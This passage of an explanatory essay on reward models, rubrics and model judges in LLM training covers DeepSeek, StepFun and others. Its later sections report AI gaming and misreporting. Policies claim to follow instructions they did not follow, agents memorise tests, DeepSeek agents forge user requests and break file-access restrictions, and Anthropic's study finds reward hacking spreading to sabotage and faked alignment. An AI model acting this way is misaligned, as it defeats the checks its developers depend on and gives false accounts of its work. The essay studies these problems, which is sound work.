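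The gap between the models varied widely by benchmark, which the overall average doesn't show. The scalar model did much worse on RMB, especially when it had to find the least harmful of several answers. But it did best on PPE Preference, which is built from the public's own choices, and on PPE Correctness, where random guessing would score 50%. On the programming questions in PPE Correctness, DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1% in a single pass, while the scalar model scored 68.8%. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer to compare against, its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%, so it is much better at comparing an answer with a known solution than at working out the solution itself.

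Liu and colleagues also argue that voting can improve a judge more than making it larger. On Reward Bench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5% with 32 votes, while a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4% in a single pass. However, the larger judge was trained on only 50,000 filtered judgements and had no reinforcement learning, because the researchers lacked the computing power. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

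Computing power is another limit. A generative judge writes a critique, while a scalar model outputs one number, and reinforcement learning may need millions of scores. Running eight judgements in parallel adds little delay, but it still uses the computing power of all eight.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Liu and colleagues did not train a policy model with their judge, DeepSeek-GRM. The benchmarks contain fixed answers, while a policy in training keeps learning to produce whatever the judge overrates, as happened with R1's helpfulness model. We therefore can't infer from the judge's 72.8% accuracy on fixed comparisons how long a policy could train against it before reward hacking set in.

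The researchers also read ten of the judge's errors on each benchmark. In most, the principles were sound but the judge applied them badly, for example because it miscounted or lacked expert knowledge. In a few, the person checking disagreed with the benchmark's label. Liu and colleagues warn that automatically generated principles could amplify biases in the training data. They recommend keeping people involved and present their method as a way to extend human oversight.

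### Model judges in DeepSeek's own models

DeepSeek was already using a model as a judge before this work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using V3's votes on answers to open-ended questions as feedback for training V3 itself. It calls this a constitutional AI approach but does not list the principles used. V3 scored 87.0% on Reward Bench with one judgement and 89.6% with six votes, compared with 88.7% for the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested. Voting added about five points on reasoning and nothing on ordinary chat. DeepSeek credits the self-feedback with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, but gives no scores for V3 without it. At an earlier stage, people still checked the example answers that V2.5 wrote for creative writing, role-play and simple questions.

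Mathematical proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training, are a clearer test of a trained judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade them. They collected 17,503 proof problems from contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier was trained by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of each proof and predict the experts' score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its score and s the experts', provided that it followed the required format.

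This reward had the same weakness as DeepSeek-GRM's, because the verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues dealt with it directly. The experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and a meta-verifier learned from those grades to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

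A correct score now earned no reward if the meta-verifier gave the analysis behind it 0 for inventing a flaw. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the same meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate.

The verifier then provided rewards for a model that wrote proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and this assessment counted for 24% of its reward. A worthless proof with an accurate self-assessment could earn 0.24, while the same proof rated as perfect would earn nothing.

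As the proofs improved, people found it harder to spot their errors, and the researchers gradually automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a real flaw. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely, and quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The verifier's early training still relied on proofs scored by experts and analyses graded by them, but Shao and colleagues do not say how many of either there were.

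The results are stronger evidence than DeepSeek-GRM's benchmark scores, because they come from a model trained on the judge's rewards, and experts graded its final proofs. Using a large amount of computation, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

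DeepSeek applied the idea to general tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, released in December 2025. Rules still scored reasoning tasks and agent tasks (those in which the model acts through software tools). A generative reward model scored answers to all other tasks, using a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek does not say who or what wrote the rubrics. A rubric gives the judge more precise guidance than four general criteria, but it can leave things out, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that policies can exploit the omissions.

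DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It still uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy model acts as its own generative reward model, using rubrics to score answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek trained specialist models for different areas this way, then trained one final model to imitate them. According to the company, letting the model use its own reasoning to judge makes the scores robust and requires "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

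DeepSeek does not report the size of that set or a comparison with a separate judge. A comparison would be valuable because a model that judges itself may reward its own false claims.

DeepSeek used human annotators, rather than the model, for the final assessment because it believed automated metrics often miss what makes an open-ended response good. It gave V4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 thirty professional tasks in Chinese, from fields such as finance, law and education, and the annotators compared the results without knowing which model had produced them. V4 won or tied 63% of the comparisons.

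## Do rules and model judges remove the need for human judgement of values?

DeepSeek says that V4 needed only a minimal set of human annotations. In systems like R1, rules and model judges took over most of the labelling, which means judging whether an answer is right or which of two answers is better. Somebody also has to decide what makes an answer good, and people disagree about whether rules and model judges can do that too.

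### The case for needing people less

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue that a model rewarded for people's opinions of its answers can't discover strategies that those people fail to appreciate. A rule-based check doesn't have this limit, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A program can instantly multiply two large primes to confirm a factorisation that no annotator could have found.

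Silver and Sutton would also base rewards on measured outcomes in the world. A fitness assistant's reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and a language tutor's on exam results. The user's reported satisfaction would adjust how the system converts these measurements into a reward, so a little human feedback would guide a lot of learning without human labels.

Many requests have no consequence that a developer can easily measure. For these, rubrics break quality into small criteria, some of which a program can check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this at Huawei for questions about images. Several models drafted a rubric for each question. If a criterion had a definite value, such as the time on a clock, one model copied the value out of the answer and a program compared it with the target. The copying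 model never saw the target, so it couldn't supply the right value itself. A judge scored the remaining criteria 0, 0.5 or 1 without seeing the image, since it might otherwise have credited an answer with facts that appeared only in the image.

Across 15 benchmarks, this beat training on final-answer checks alone by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points on three collections of training questions. The gains are small, and the researchers used the same benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint of each run. The benchmarks cover tasks such as mathematics, counting and reading documents, where answers are mostly right or wrong, so the result supports rubrics as a finer measure of correctness but doesn't test them on values.

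### The case that the decision only moves

Someone has to choose what each rule checks. The fitness assistant gets no reward for exercise that the user enjoys unless a developer includes enjoyment or the user complains. A model judge likewise reflects the preferences in its training labels, as with DeepSeek-GRM, or the principles in its prompt, as in Constitutional AI.

| Source of the reward | What supplies each label | Who decides what is good |
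|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Annotators | The annotators, and the developers who instruct them |
| Answer key or tests | A program | Whoever chose the tasks and wrote the key |
| Model judge | A model | Whoever chose its principles, rubrics and training labels |
| Consequences | Measurements | Whoever chose the measurements, and the user who reports satisfaction |

Silver and Sutton's scheme therefore still relies on human judgement, but that judgement comes from a user who has seen the result of an answer rather than an annotator who rates the answer in advance. This is a real improvement if the user can judge the result, but much less of one if the answer harms somebody else.

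The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes a different objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future agents may have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, than with language models, but strongly disagrees that developers already know, even roughly, how to make such agents follow commands or care about human welfare. If a person's feedback is part of the reward, an agent can score higher by pressuring that person or exploiting the way the system records the feedback.

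The best reply is that an agent in early training is too weak to coerce anyone, and its clumsy attempts at manipulation would earn disapproval, so it might learn to avoid manipulation before it became good at it. Nobody has tested this on the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind. Even if the reply is right, it only shows that an agent could come to pursue the goal people chose, and people would still have to choose that goal.

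### "Should I tell my father his diagnosis?"

Suppose a woman asks an assistant about her father, who has advanced cancer. The doctors have told the family but not him, and her brother doesn't want him told.

A rule can check very little here. A program can confirm that the reply is in her language, stays under 300 words and links only to pages that exist, but these checks are irrelevant to what she should do.

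A rubric can check much more, including whether the reply asks if her father has ever said how much he would want to know, avoids inventing a prognosis, mentions the treatment decisions he can make only if he knows, suggests talking to his doctors, and offers words she could use. People who disagree about the advice could still agree on most of these criteria. Physicians have written many similar criteria, each weighted by importance, for HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that *Rubricon* (2026) uses to test automatically written rubrics.

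The weights are where the disagreement comes back. Suppose a judge scores two replies out of 10. Reply A urges her to tell him soon, and gets 9 for honesty, 5 for kindness and 8 for respecting his autonomy. Reply B advises waiting until he asks, and gets 4, 9 and 5. If kindness has weight w and the other two values share the rest equally, the totals are

$$A = 8.5(1-w) + 5w, \qquad B = 4.5(1-w) + 9w.$$

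A and B receive equal reward when the weight on kindness, w, is 0.5. Training pushes the policy towards A if the weight is lower and towards B if it is higher, even if the judge scores every criterion perfectly.

Some scoring formulas use strict cutoffs. Yu and colleagues mark certain criteria as essential and give no reward to an answer that fails any of them. If a developer marks honesty as essential and sets the pass mark at 5, reply B earns nothing, however kind it is.

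Even applying the word "autonomy" requires a choice. Respecting the father's autonomy means telling him if he wants to compare treatments, but it may mean not telling him if he once told his doctor that he never wanted to hear bad news. Measuring consequences doesn't settle the matter either, because someone still has to weigh his peace of mind next week against his chance to put his affairs in order.

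A defender of rubrics could point to a third reply, which advises her to find out gently how much he wants to know. That reply would score well under most weights, and good advice often avoids a conflict of values in this way. But if he refuses to discuss his illness and has to choose a treatment this week, the assistant has to rank honesty, kindness and autonomy.

### Do models write the criteria that people would write?

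A model could perhaps write the rubric too, including the weights, but in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), judging with model-written rubrics was considerably less reliable than judging with expert-written ones. The benchmark contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, many with misleading surface features, and the experts wrote separate criteria from the instructions alone.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, measured the mismatch on 542 of these prompts. They trained a small model, ReVeR, to reason about the instruction and then write criteria. It recovered 31% of the experts' criteria for chat and 47% for prompts that test instruction-following, which was better than two rival systems.

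Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its rubric led a fixed judge to score the labelled better answer higher. Average accuracy on eleven preference tests rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the rubrics included fewer of the criteria that experts thought the task required, with the share falling to 27% and 39%. Ties earned no reward, so the writer shifted towards graded qualities such as accuracy, which usually separate two answers. It dropped many yes-or-no requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

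Two experts might also choose different criteria, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a criterion is bad. However, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written health rubrics caught some of the general intent but missed clinically grounded criteria. Those omissions probably matter in medicine. The models came closest to human rubrics when they could retrieve human-written examples or were fine-tuned on them, so the improvement also came from people's criteria.

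Liu and Wang also trained policies against several judges, which DeepSeek had not done with DeepSeek-GRM. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and used GRPO. The table compares ReVeR, after reinforcement learning, with Rubric-ARM, a rival judge that compares answers only by reading them.

| | Before training | Trained with Rubric-ARM | Trained with ReVeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests, scored by a model) | 52.9 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
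| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 53.1 | 55.6 | 54.6 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions, average) | 77.0 | 73.8 | 80.9 |
| MulDimIF (checkable instructions) | 51.7 | 39.3 | 55.6 |
| Answers claiming to have followed the instructions, out of 541 | 1 | 56 | at most 2 |

After training with Rubric-ARM, the policy ended some answers with a statement that it had done what the user asked, though it followed instructions less often. Its score on Arena-Hard was much higher, but most of that gain disappeared after the adjustment for style. Rubric-ARM had been the more accurate of the two rubric judges on fixed comparisons, so accuracy there was a poor guide to how well it would train a policy. ReVeR's judge can run a short program to count words or letters, and a policy can't change the count by adding a statement that the answer meets the limit. This is good evidence for combining judges with rules,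 but the rules help only with criteria that a program can check, which excludes most of what matters to the woman asking about her father.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Model judges that write critiques are appealing partly because people can read their reasons and object to them, but this works only if those reasons influenced the verdict.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to write a rubric, compare two answers on each criterion and then pick a winner. The judges were tested on HelpSteer3, where people had explained their preferences in writing. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final choice raised the judge's accuracy at picking the winner from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge had apparently learned to pick a winner on other grounds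 and then fill in the rubric to match. The exact figures also depend on the model that turned the human explanations into reference evaluations and did the scoring.

The problem is at least partly fixable. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model that is given one criterion at a time, without the judge's overall verdict, and rewarded the judge for matching its assessments. They also used reference rubrics to guide the judge's choice of criteria. Accuracy rose to 76.7% on the final choice and 65.8% on individual criteria. However, they trained the separate model on a larger model's evaluations, keeping only those that matched existing preference labels.

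Commercial developers use similar corrections. For Step 3.5 Flash, the Chinese company StepFun used rules for logic and code and a judge for open-ended requests. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a second model cut the judge's reward when the judge reached the right preference through flawed reasoning. In a short trial, this improved every benchmark by 0.5–3%. StepFun's rubric for research reports originally let a judge mark a criterion as partly satisfied. These middle marks often disagreed with experts' preferences, so the company converted all marks to pass or fail.

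Correcting a judge's reasons means deciding which reasons are good. *RIGHTDIFF* (2026), by Chen, Huang and colleagues, rewards a judge only if it picks the right winner and bases its choice on differences that match reference evidence. The instructions for producing that evidence count a difference as material if it affects facts, reasoning or explicit requirements. Length and decoration don't count unless the user asked for them. These criteria are sensible for most questions, but in a reply about a dying father, tone may be the most important difference, and the instructions don't list it as material.

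### Are rules exploited as well?

A policy cannot earn reward from a rule by flattery, but rules may not check everything a task requires. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. In a database task, for example, visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both at once.

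Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

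Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent clearly cheated by building a "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But a gap also appears when an agent tries honestly and fails to make its features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits honest failure at least as well as cheating. Either way, the visible tests made the software look much better than it was.

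DeepSeek has found its own agents taking deliberate shortcuts during training and testing. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the isolated computing environments where the company has run its agents since V3.2. Some agents searched these environments for leftover answers, tried to forge requests from the user or looked online for existing solutions. When engineers restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. DeepSeek concludes that checking the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended, and that no single mechanism prevents such behaviour. It doesn't report how common these incidents were.

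One reply is that developers can find and fix exploits as they do other bugs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi had an agent attack its model's training environments, and fixed the exploits it found until it could find no more. Many of these had not appeared during training. This is a strong reply, but a more capable policy may find exploits that the agent missed. People also have to decide what counts as cheating. For example, installing a published software package is normally good programming practice, but it defeats the purpose if the task was to write what the package does.

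### Does learning to cheat affect other behaviour?

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025) found that a model that learns to cheat on coding tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. The researchers taught a model about ways to exploit tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. As it learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims and attempt sabotage. Training on human preferences in ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in that setting, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

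Preventing the cheating helped, as did making the safety training more varied. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared, presumably because cheating no longer implied being a model that breaks rules. The reward was the same with or without this statement, so what the model learned from it depended on how people had described the task. The researchers had deliberately supplied knowledge of exploits, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread to wider misconduct, but not how often ordinary training causes this.

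### Who sets the standard now?

Companies still write down what they want from their models. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. Three of them are honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which are close to the three considerations in the question about the father. Critics can object that one company is choosing values for a very large number of users, but a public document is easier to dispute than the unpublished choices of unnamed annotators. OpenAI also asks its models to serve what users value, within limits it sets. This leaves some decisions to users but doesn't settle what a model should do when a daughter and her father value different things.

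Mathematics may need such judgements less than other fields, because a program can check a complete formal proof. But in September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, protested against AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The companies can fairly answer that a correct proof is correct whatever anyone thinks of it, and that mathematicians can learn from it. They could also reward models for clear explanations, but they would then need mathematicians, or a model trained on mathematicians' opinions, to judge which explanations are clear.
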